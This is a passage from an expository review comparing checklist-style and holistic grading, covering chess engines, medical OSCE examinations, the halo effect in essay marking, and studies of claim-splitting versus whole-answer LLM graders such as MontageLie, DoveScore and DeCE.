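Some networks play chess well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained one on 15 billion scores that Stockfish 16 had given to possible moves. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its skill still comes from search, because it learned to predict scores that Stockfish produced by looking ahead. Chase and Simon thought that masters develop in a similar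 way, with years of slow reasoning turning into fast perception.

Such a network can also judge positions in which a material count is misleading. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through, and the game is a draw despite the extra material. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows its network recognizing a fortress and finding the only move that keeps the draw. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the network succeeds.

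The pattern judgment of the network trained on Stockfish's scores depends on having seen similar positions, much like that of Chase and Simon's master. The network falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

A network's judgment is also hard to turn back into a list of human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many such concepts inside AlphaZero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of the network trained on Stockfish's scores, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use the same information in another form, or they may rely on patterns that have no human name.

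### Teaching grandmasters a concept without naming it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns of that second kind and tried to teach them to people. They took lines of play that AlphaZero preferred and lines that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity at each step $t$ as a list of numbers, $z_t^+$ for the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the rejected one. They then looked for a set of weights $v$, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

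$$v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{at every step.}$$

Each $v$ is a candidate concept. The researchers eliminated the 97.6% that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, then dropped any remaining concepts that human games represented as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

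| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and "solved" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. With those reservations, the results suggest that experts can pick up a useful pattern from examples even when nobody can describe it well.

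One of the puzzles is a harder case for summed features than Morphy's checkmate. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3, seemingly wasting a move. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six, with no quick checkmate to follow. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and without that pawn the same sacrifice loses.

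Whether the sacrifice is good or bad therefore depends on the pawn's advance. A fixed bonus for provoking the advance would have to be huge to justify giving up a queen, and would then distort the score of every ordinary position with a pawn on h6. A rubric could include "the sacrifice works because the pawn is on h6", but the grandmaster who missed the idea could not have written that criterion.

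### A score for the move but not for the commentary

The neural evaluation NNUE replaced the hand-written one because it won more games. It had learned from millions of scored positions, and any error that mattered could lose it a game. Holistic essay graders usually haven't been tested this way, so NNUE's success is no reason to trust a grader just because it reads the whole text. The nearest equivalent for written reasoning is to label a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer.

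A grader of reasons also depends on what the player can put into words. Chase and Simon thought a master's perception of the board was so fast that it was "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". A master who sees the right move may explain it badly, or invent an explanation afterwards. Suppose that two commentators explain Morphy's queen move:

> White gives up the queen to pull the knight away. The rook then gives checkmate on d8, because the bishop guards that square.

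> White gives up the queen because his pieces are active and Black's king is still in the middle. Black's remaining rook and bishop have not moved.

An engine scores only the move, so it gives both commentators the same score. An atomic-claim grader can also give both full marks, because every statement they make about the board is true. But only the first comment explains why the move wins, while the second would apply equally to a queen sacrifice that loses.

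## Checklists against overall ratings in human examinations

Medical examinations come closer than chess to showing how people grade reasoning. For decades, examiners have watched candidates deal with patients and scored each performance both with a checklist and with an overall rating.

### Two scores for one performance

Most of these comparisons use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s. Candidates move around a circuit of timed stations and carry out a task at each, such as taking a patient's history or stitching skin. Many stations have a standardized patient, someone trained to present the same case the same way to every candidate. In the exams that Khan and Khan (2025) analyzed in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, students had six minutes at each of ten stations.

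A checklist divides the task into items that experts chose beforehand, such as "asks about sleep" or "supplies oxygen". In the classic form, the examiner marks each item as done or not done, and the score is the number done. For an overall rating, usually called a global rating, the examiner judges the whole performance on a scale, such as 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). Some overall ratings are themselves sums of scores on a few broad scales, such as knowledge, communication and empathy.

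An examiner who uses a checklist works much like an atomic-claim grader that has a fixed rubric and adds up the scores, and an examiner who gives an overall rating works much like a holistic grader. But unlike a machine that checks one claim at a time, the checklist examiner has seen the whole performance.

### Experienced doctors with the lowest checklist scores

The belief that checklists miss expertise rests mainly on one experiment. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family practice residents and 14 qualified family physicians. Each participant held 15-minute interviews with two standardized patients at psychiatry stations.

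The experienced physicians scored significantly higher than the residents and the clerks on the overall ratings, but significantly lower than both on the checklists. Checklists that were merely too easy would not explain this reversal, because all three groups would then have scored close together near the top.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual explanation for why experts tick fewer boxes on a checklist. A checklist rewards thoroughness, which is how novices approach a problem, while experts are very accurate without necessarily being thorough. They gather fewer findings and choose them better.

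For example, suppose a checklist has five questions on each of four possible causes of a patient's low mood. A student asks four questions about every cause and gets 16 ticks out of 20. An experienced doctor asks one question about each cause, and the answers rule out two of them. The doctor then asks all the remaining questions about the other two, for a total of 12 ticks. The doctor knows more than the student about the two remaining causes, but scores 60% to the student's 80%.

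The questions about a single cause partly substitute for one another, like the auditor's two checks on customer debts, but the checklist gives full credit for each, which in this case favors the less expert candidate.

It is less clear that the physicians in the experiment asked only a few well-aimed questions. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, looked for the cause in video recordings of interviews by the same numbers of clerks, residents and physicians. They classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. All three groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or over 90 per interview, so the physicians must still have asked about 60 questions per interview on average.

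The groups differed significantly only in their use of summary statements. That is suggestive, since doctors use summaries to put a patient's answers together, but it was one of several comparisons. The researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were subtle and "not amenable to counting and classification". They had coded each utterance by type, not content, so the physicians could have asked nearly as many questions as the clerks while skipping more of those on the checklist.

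Experience is also the experiment's measure of quality. Experienced doctors may have lower checklist scores because they have become careless, and examiners may rate them highly because they seem confident. Experience predicted accuracy poorly among Meehl's psychologists and the Flemish family doctors. Two psychiatric interviews aren't enough to determine whether the checklist score or the overall rating was more accurate.

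### Larger examinations

Wood and Pugh (2019) tested how far the finding generalizes, using 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings with training but no rise in checklist scores. At 13 stations, both rose equally. They concluded that checklists can capture growing expertise and that the choice of format should depend on the exam's purpose.

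This is strong evidence against a general rule that checklists miss expertise. It doesn't quite contradict the 1999 result, because the most senior candidates here were fourth-year residents, and Hodges and colleagues found the reversal between residents and doctors who had finished training. A checklist could track progress during training but fail to track it afterwards.

Overall ratings have a modest advantage over checklists in surgical examinations. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, who operated on models at eight stations. One surgeon at each station filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating. The separate rating is useful because an examiner who has just completed a checklist may base the overall rating on it.

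The checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training. Adding the overall rating from the same surgeon raised this to 71%. Using the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations gave very similar results, so the ratings' advantage didn't come only from surgeons recognizing senior residents. Filling in a checklist first did not make the ratings more reliable or valid.

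In *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996), examiners also used the two formats separately, scoring 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with a single overall rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable, and their scores correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test.

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, cite a systematic review of 45 studies which found that the evidence for checklists was better than earlier work had suggested. In its pooled results, checklist scores and overall ratings correlated at 0.76. Agreement between examiners was similar for the two formats, with a reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings. Overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. About half of the studies concerned surgery,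 where the steps are easier to list than they are in a conversation.

Recent results from medical students show a similar overlap. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.86 between checklist scores and broad ratings for 71 students. Examiners completed the broad ratings before adding up the checklist. Khan and Khan found that the two scores shared 35% to 87% of their variance across 20 stations. They report weaker agreement in history-taking, but their five history stations ranged from 40% to 85%, so the type of task explains only part of the variation between stations.

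In all of these student exams, one examiner gave both scores, which probably raises the correlation between them. Exam designers also treat a low correlation as a sign of a faulty station. Pell, Homer and Fuller study such gaps as part of checking an exam's quality in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*. If schools repair or drop stations where the two scores disagree, established exams will contain few tasks where a checklist misses something.

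### A reliable checklist and an unreliable one

The strongest result for checklists comes from heart ultrasound. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants scan the same healthy man. An expert rated each recording overall from 1 to 5 without knowing who had made it, and later completed a checklist worth up to 440 points. The median checklist scores were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Both formats separated all three groups, and they correlated almost equally with seniority (0.74 for the checklist and 0.76 for the rating).

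A second expert scored ten of the scans. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement was 0.95 on the checklist total and only 0.61 on the overall rating. But the experts graded the quality of each feature of each image from 1 to 5, rather than ticking items off, and gave 0 for an image that the doctor had not recorded. When Nielsen and colleagues used the average checklist grade instead of the total, agreement fell to 0.66. Much of the checklist's reliability therefore probably came from counting which images existed, which two experts are unlikely to disagree about.

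The instructions also told everyone to record the full set of recommended images, which left experts little room for shortcuts. Even so, one consultant scored only 109 points, just below the median intern, although no consultant had an overall rating below 3, the highest any intern achieved. That consultant may have recorded a few good images and omitted the rest, which would fit the explanation for the 1999 result, but the published figures don't show the reason.

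Dankbaar and colleagues found nearly the opposite in emergency care. They assessed 144 Dutch family-practice residents, each on one simulated emergency, such as a stroke or severe bleeding. The examiner used a checklist to mark whether each of about ten critical decisions was correct and timely. The checklist score correlated at only 0.19 with the examiner's overall rating, while a set of nine broader scales for clinical and communication skills correlated with that rating at 0.85.

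Several features of the exam would have lowered the 0.19 figure. In three of the four emergencies, the average checklist score was above 90%, so there was little difference between residents to measure. In the fourth, the average was 40%, although the overall ratings were as high as in the others. Pooling the four cases therefore mixed differences between checklists with differences between residents.

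The checklist was unreliable too. When eight examiners scored videos of 22 residents, their agreement was 0.30 on whether decisions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely, compared with 0.50 for the overall rating. The examiners, who came from different specialties, explained afterwards that they had disagreed about which items were relevant. Even with "supplies oxygen" listed as a separate item, examiners could disagree about whether the patient needed it, because their judgment depended on the case as a whole.

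In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), 12 examiners scored videos of 12 students performing four tasks. The average score was 77% on the checklists and 67% on the rating scales. Read and colleagues point out that a student who fumbles repeatedly before completing a step gets the same tick as one who does it quickly and well. So a checklist can overrate poor work as well as underrate expert work.

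The next table compares the reliability of checklists and overall ratings. The rows report different kinds of consistency, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Examination | Consistency measured | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (Regehr and colleagues) | Between stations | 0.79 | 0.85 when given alone, 0.89 after a checklist |
| Heart ultrasound (Nielsen and colleagues) | Between two experts | 0.95 | 0.61 |
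| Emergency care (Dankbaar and colleagues) | Between eight examiners | 0.30 for correct, 0.39 for timely | 0.50 |
| Veterinary skills, experienced examiners (Read and colleagues) | Across examiners and stations | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Veterinary skills, new examiners (Read and colleagues) | Across examiners and stations | 0.42 | 0.70 |

*Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, which used simulated emergencies in children, found agreement above 0.9 between examiners for both formats. It attributes this to careful design, testing and examiner training.

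Scores can also be reliable because they consistently measure the wrong thing. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* used data from 1,587 candidates for a medical license. In two psychiatric cases, one doctor completed a checklist and another a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. The items on the rating scales were more consistent with each other than those on the checklists. But the rating-scale scores correlated most highly with the interaction ratings, which suggests they may partly have measured bedside manner. A candidate's manner stays similar from station to station, so it would also make overall ratings look more reliable.

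### Better lists

James, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Tools Used in Assessing Technical Skills and Operative Competence*, reviewed 105 studies of training in orthopedic surgery. They found that checklist scores reach a ceiling early, and that checklists do not capture the quality of a performance or allow for more than one acceptable way to do an operation. Overall ratings could distinguish competent surgeons from experts, but they needed expert examiners and were more prone to bias.

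Those faults occur mostly in lists of small yes-or-no items, which exam designers have moved away from. In the final-year exam that Homer and colleagues studied, a typical station has about 13 items. Some items, such as prescribing, combine several small steps, and the examiner grades them as inadequate, adequate or excellent. Important items carry more points. This resembles keeping claim 7 in the cyclist's note whole and giving it extra weight.

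When Homer and colleagues rescored the exam with a simpler scheme to test the weights, the result changed for only eight candidates, or 3%. That agrees with Dawes's finding that the exact weights hardly matter for ranking people. But the eight were presumably close to the pass mark. If the borderline group is about a tenth of the candidates, as Homer and colleagues assumed, the choice of weights changed the result for about 30% of that group. The weighted scores also matched examiners' overall grades somewhat better than the simpler scores did.

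### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Essay markers have the same choice of formats. Analytic marking gives separate marks for qualities such as organization, content and grammar, while holistic marking gives one mark for the whole essay. The education researcher Sadler (2009) argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that criteria fixed in advance cannot capture how the qualities of a piece of work combine.

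An essay might wander from its question for two pages and then show that the digression contained the answer. A marker with a criterion for keeping to the topic will deduct points for the digression, and a marker with a criterion for originality may give some back. Neither criterion covers what makes the essay good, which is that the ending changes the value of the digression. Without that ending, the digression would deserve the deduction.

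Sadler prefers that the marker judge the whole work first and then give reasons for the judgment. Such a marker can mention the digression even though nobody had listed it. Sadler considers the theoretical support for analytic marking weak and holds that such marking often leads to unsound judgments.

This argument is strong against fixed lists, but it doesn't show that the reasons a marker gives afterwards are the ones that produced the verdict. A marker may form a verdict for a bad reason, such as dislike of the writer's opinions, and then find respectable reasons to support it. Analytic marking makes this harder because it commits the marker to criteria before anyone has read the essay. Essays also have no agreed outcome, like a blood clot or a checkmate, that could show which marks were unsound, so researchers mostly measure how well markers agree instead.

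### The halo effect in essay marks

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) analyzed marks from 80 trained raters who had each marked the same 140 English essays, nearly all by second-language learners. The raters gave each essay an overall mark from 0 to 100, then marks from 0 to 10 on ten aspects, including accuracy, logic and involvement.

The overall marks were slightly more consistent than the marks for any of the ten aspects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overall marks scored 0.30 and the aspects 0.17 to 0.28. Among the 12 most consistent raters, the overall marks scored 0.58 and the aspects 0.41 to 0.54. These figures compare the overall mark with one aspect at a time. An average of all ten aspects would have less noise than any one of them, and might be as consistent as the overall mark.

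The ten aspects measured nearly the same thing. After scores were adjusted for how strict the 12 raters were, the overall mark correlated at 0.99 with complexity, 0.98 with logic and 0.98 with willingness to communicate. Some of this overlap is real, because good writers tend to be good at many things. Another likely cause is the halo effect, described by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, in which an overall impression influences each separate score. A rater who likes an essay therefore overrates its grammar and logic.

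Bannò and colleagues picked one rater at random for each essay and compared that rater's marks with the panel's adjusted score for logic. The rater's overall mark correlated more strongly with that score (0.76) than the rater's mark for logic did (0.72). The raters had given their overall marks first, which may have strengthened the halo effect. The separate marks still contained some information of their own, since single raters did better than chance at identifying which aspects of an essay were weak relative to the same writer's other scores.

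The halo effect is usually a fault, because a student who wants to know whether the grammar was poor learns only that the marker disliked the essay. But it can also bring a configural judgment into a sum. Suppose that a marker's score $s_i$ on each criterion mixes the essay's real quality on that criterion, $q_i$, with the marker's overall impression, $G$:

$$s_i=(1-h)\,q_i+h\,G,$$

where $h$ is the strength of the halo. The average over all criteria is then

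$$\bar s=(1-h)\,\bar q+h\,G.$$

If the separate qualities of the essay with the digression average 5 out of 10, but the marker thinks it deserves 9 as a whole, the analytic mark is 5 with no halo and 7 with $h=0.5$. In the second case, the marker has given credit for how the parts combine, although no criterion covers it. The halo would raise the mark just as much if the overall impression were mere prejudice.

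### From examiners to machine graders

The penalty for skipping items comes from adding up points over a fixed list, so it should also occur with any machine grader that uses a fixed rubric. An answer that rules out a diagnosis in one sentence will miss the rubric's points for discussing it further. A precision score like FActScore has no fixed list of expected items, so it would not penalize the omission.

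OSCE candidates were also short of time, so each question they asked left less time for others. A language model can cover every item on a rubric and still explain how the findings fit together if it is allowed to write a long answer. With models, rubrics may therefore encourage padding more than they lower the scores of expert answers.

Examinees change how they treat a patient depending on how they expect to be scored. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the broad ratings, and students who expected ratings did the reverse. Those expecting a checklist asked many closed questions to collect facts, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient.

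The reliability figures apply less well to model graders. Human examiners disagree because they have different training, get tired and see a performance only once. A developer can run the same grader many times or give it clearer instructions, so we can't tell from human results whether its claim-by-claim scores or its overall verdicts will be more consistent.

A checker that receives only a single claim and a source forms no overall impression that could influence its verdict, so it has no equivalent of the human halo effect. Human checklist scores may agree with overall ratings partly because the examiner has seen the whole performance. A correlation like 0.76 therefore probably overstates how closely isolated checks would track a judgment of the whole.

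Models that read the whole essay for each criterion are an intermediate case. Bannò and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, for each score in a separate prompt. The model's overall mark correlated more strongly with the human panel's complexity score (0.93) than its complexity mark did (0.85). Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, also found that open models agreed with human markers better on overall scores than on separate traits, but the two kinds of score came from different sets of essays.

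## Claim-by-claim and whole-answer LLM graders compared

A grader that checks each claim alone will almost never notice when a text misleads as a whole but every statement in it is true. Researchers have tested LLM graders for this weakness. They have also compared graders that split answers into claims with graders that read answers whole, using factual questions, legal questions and everyday requests.

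### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of summaries that put true statements in a misleading order. In the paper's example, Mike hit Amy, the two broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. If a summary puts the movies first, then the blow, then the breakup, each statement is still true, but it looks as if Mike hit Amy because she went out with John.

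They started with 1,303 summaries of literary texts and TV episodes, each paired with its full source. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, listed each summary's events in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as having happened after everything written so far. Its instructions discouraged unnecessary linking phrases, so the new summary is false mostly because its events are in the wrong order.

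The degree of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. For $n$ events it is

$$D=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

In the misleading story about Amy, the movies come before both of the other events, so two of the three pairs are wrong and $D$ is 2/3. Zheng and colleagues made four rearranged versions of each summary. The easiest to detect has 80–90% of its pairs in the wrong order and the hardest has 5–15%. A summary of ten events has 45 pairs, so its hardest version reverses only three to six of them. Two people checked 200 of the rearranged summaries and found that, at every level of difficulty, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% still contained the same events.

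Each grader then scored how well the summaries matched their sources. The AUC, here on a scale of 100, measures how well those scores separate true summaries from rearranged ones, and guessing gives 50. SummaC and AlignScore check one sentence at a time. Zheng and colleagues designed the DoveScore grader to fix the problem.

| Grader | What it checks | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
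| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC, better version | Single sentences | 56.54 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single claims and the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance. It tended to give high scores to both true and rearranged summaries, so it overvalued bad combinations of true claims. Chiang and Lee found the same kind of error with biographies that merge two people.

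Reading the whole text helped, but an AUC of 64.23 is still poor. Stronger models would probably do better, but a stronger checker would not fix FActScore, because a true summary and its rearranged version yield nearly the same claims. Even a splitter that preserved every stated relation would help little, since the summaries only imply the false cause.

The sentence-level graders' small advantage over FActScore may come from something other than their larger units. They use different checking models. Also, a crude measure that counts the word pairs a summary shares with its source reached 54.71, which suggests that the rearranged summaries differ slightly in wording too.

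### Putting the order back

DoveScore keeps the claims separate and adds a check on one relation between them. Its splitter sorts the claims into events and descriptions, and its checker compares each claim with the source. A third component takes the events that passed and lists them twice, in the source's order and in the summary's order. The score is

$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events, $S_E$ is the share of events that are correct, $S_D$ is the share of descriptions that are correct, and $S_O$ is $1-D$ for the two lists.

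If the misleading story about Amy also contains one accurate description of her, $\alpha$ is 3/4 and $S_O$ is 1/3. The score is then

$$\tfrac34\times1\times\tfrac13+\tfrac14\times1=0.5,$$

while FActScore would give the same story full marks. Because the formula multiplies $S_E$ by $S_O$, true events earn full credit only if they are also in the right order. This is an interaction term of the kind a plain average lacks.

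With the same underlying model, DoveScore's average AUC was 14.8 points higher than FActScore's. It was only one point higher than the AUC of the model reading the whole text, and slightly lower on the hardest summaries. So a grader that works from separate claims can match a holistic one on this test, provided its designer knows which relation matters. Checking order doesn't help with the cyclist's note, where the pulse and blood pressure are abnormal at the same time. If a summary keeps the right order but implies the wrong cause, DoveScore's order check won't detect the error.

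DoveScore also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text, because splitting only the descriptions more finely gives the order of events less weight. If the splitter produces three accurate descriptions of Amy instead of one, $\alpha$ falls to 1/2 and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the story is just as misleading. A difference of this size is plausible, since Wanner and colleagues found that one splitter produced twice as many claims as another from the same biographies. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues had already asked in 2022, in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, whether finer splitting always improves factuality scores.

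### Incomplete answers

MontageLie tests whether graders notice a bad combination. Zhang tested whether they notice that something is missing. Each grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single prompt:

- The answer-splitting grader divides the candidate into claims and checks each one against the reference.
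- The holistic grader judges the candidate as a whole, with instructions to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- The reference-splitting grader divides the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- The two-way grader splits both texts.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, ASQA's are ambiguous and need answers that cover several readings, and QAMPARI's have long lists as answers. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a misconception. For ASQA and QAMPARI, it was the first half of the correct answers.

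The next table shows how often each design chose the right label on ASQA. Zhang ran only two of the designs with Sonnet 4.6.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer | 77.75% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.75% | 81.0% |
| Splits both | 90.0% | 80.25% | 75.5% | – |
| Splits the reference | 97.5% | 93.25% | 86.75% | – |

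The holistic grader beat the answer-splitting grader by 7.25 to 15.5 points and used fewer tokens. Half of the candidates were exact copies, so a grader that marked everything as supported would score 50%. The answer-splitting grader did not score much higher than that with GPT-4.1, which detected only 16% of the incomplete answers, or with Gemini Flash Lite, which detected 12.5%. When the same models split the reference instead, they detected 87% and 74.5%.

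On QAMPARI, the holistic grader was ahead by 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, the grader that splits answers into claims did at least as well with every model, and significantly better with two of the four. That makes sense, because checking claims one by one shows where a misconception contradicts the reference but can't catch an omission, which leaves no claim to check.

The answer-splitting grader was still less accurate than the holistic grader when its prompt told it to consider completeness. In a smaller test with 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 got 78% right with that instruction and between 88% and 94% right with three versions of the holistic prompt.

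Zhang also tried a hybrid grader, which had to judge the answer as a whole but report lists of supported and unsupported claims, as the answer-splitting grader does. It got 80% right with Opus 4.6 and 62% with GPT-4.1. On the same answers, the answer-splitting grader got 78% and 58%, and the holistic grader got 88% and 72%. The reporting format may therefore account for much of the gap. Only the holistic grader's format has a field for "unsupported or missing points", which reminds the grader to look for omissions. There were only 50 answers, though, so a single verdict changes a score by two percentage points.

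### A different standard of completeness

The ranking on ASQA also depends on what counts as a good answer. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers treated as incomplete in the dataset. For example, Zhang accepted as correct an answer that gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, although the reference also covered its passage.

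By Zhang's labels, the answer-splitting grader was right on 54, 54 and 55 of the 60 answers with the three main models, the holistic grader on 52, 53 and 53, and the reference-splitting grader on 50, 51 and 52. The order reversed because the graders that were best at spotting omissions now lost points for doing so. The graders differ by only a few verdicts, and Zhang was the only labeler. *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*, an earlier version of the paper, had reported that human labels confirmed the original ranking.

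Another check used 100 answers written by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each in full and in a shortened version. The holistic grader again agreed with the intended labels more often than the answer-splitting grader. The reference-splitting grader accepted only 16–38% of the full answers. This test was messy because nobody had confirmed that the full answers were complete, and 25 of the shortened ones were the full answer with an extra period. Still, it suggests that a grader that requires everything in the reference may mark down a good answer for leaving out what the question didn't need. The checklists on which experienced physicians scored badly carry the same risk.

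These results don't test interactions between facts, because an incomplete ASQA answer just leaves out half of a list, and no candidate answer in the study connects facts well or badly. The results are still relevant to the cyclist's note, which would keep its perfect score without claim 7. A grader that splits a reference answer into claims could catch that omission if the reference answer states what the two findings mean together and the splitter keeps that statement whole.

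### Legal answers and two kinds of expert score

The best case for splitting comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, developed a grader called DeCE, which works in both directions. It splits a model's answer into claims and checks them against an expert's answer, which gives precision $P$. It also turns the required parts of the expert's answer into criteria and checks whether the model's answer meets each one, which gives recall $R$. Yu and colleagues combined them as

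$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

which favors recall. An answer with perfect recall and half its claims supported scores 0.83, and an answer with perfect precision that meets half the criteria scores 0.56.

Four American legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, judged 100 answers from five models in the same two-part way. DeCE's scores correlated with theirs at 0.78. A holistic grader's scores correlated at only 0.35, though it used the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also saw the expert's answer.

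The experts had also given each of GPT-4o's answers to the full set of 224 questions an overall score from 0 to 4. The ranking reversed when Yu and colleagues compared the graders with those scores.

| Grader | Correlation with experts' criterion-based scores | Correlation with experts' overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Holistic | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each grader agreed better with experts who had scored in its own format. The two columns cover different sets of answers, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The holistic grader was given the same 0–4 scale and grade descriptions as the experts who gave overall scores, which would raise its agreement with them anyway. Its higher agreement therefore doesn't show that those scores reflected how the parts of an answer fit together, or that DeCE missed this.

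Splitting alone doesn't explain DeCE's success in the first column. RAGChecker, another grader that compares separate claims in both directions, correlated with the experts' criterion-based scores at only 0.38, about the same as the holistic grader. DeCE's main advantage was probably its criteria, which came from what an expert had marked as required for each question. Dawes similarly concluded that, in prediction, choosing the right things to add up matters more than how one adds them.

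The model wrote most of the criteria. Experts reviewed 979 of its criteria, left 87% unchanged, revised 12%, rejected seven and added 20 of their own. One criterion originally required an answer to say that Missouri's appellate courts apply the "substantial evidence" standard. The expert added that they do so when upholding a lower court's findings. Without that condition, an answer could apply the standard in the wrong situation and still meet the criterion.

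Precision and overall quality can also rank models in opposite orders. The holistic grader rated 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers excellent, compared with only 17% of those from a smaller model trained on legal texts. The smaller model had the higher median precision, at about 0.50 versus 0.42 for Gemini. Yu and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, since Gemini's recall was close to perfect. A developer who selected models by precision alone would choose the one with far fewer excellent answers.

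DeCE's results by question type come closest to showing a penalty on sound reasoning. Answers about basic concepts averaged 0.87 for recall and 0.55 for precision. On questions that called for legal reasoning or asked for a particular source, recall was about 0.57 and precision was below 0.4. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to weakness in the models, and they may well be right, but they also acknowledge that DeCE counts a valid authority or line of argument as unsupported if the expert's answer doesn't include it. Questions that need reasoning probably allow more of these alternatives, so the grader may have caused part of the drop. Finding out how much would require rereading the rejected claims.

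DeCE's developers still rely on it. In *Thomson* (2026), their report on training models for legal and other professional work, they say they use separate prompts for the precision and recall checks so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the other.

### Scores for separate qualities

Other graders split the judgment into aspects instead of splitting the text into claims. In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare two answers on aspects such as accuracy and helpfulness. The model names the aspects, unless the task supplies them. It scores both answers on each aspect and gives each aspect a percentage weight, and a calculator adds up the weighted scores. The model sets the weights from the question alone, so it can't give extra weight to something unexpected in an answer, as a person would to the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

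The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 39.6%, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. An earlier version, *Decompose and Aggregate* (2024), gives results for two simpler methods. In one, the model scores both answers directly, and in the other it explains its reasoning before giving overall scores. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with human preferences, excluding ties.

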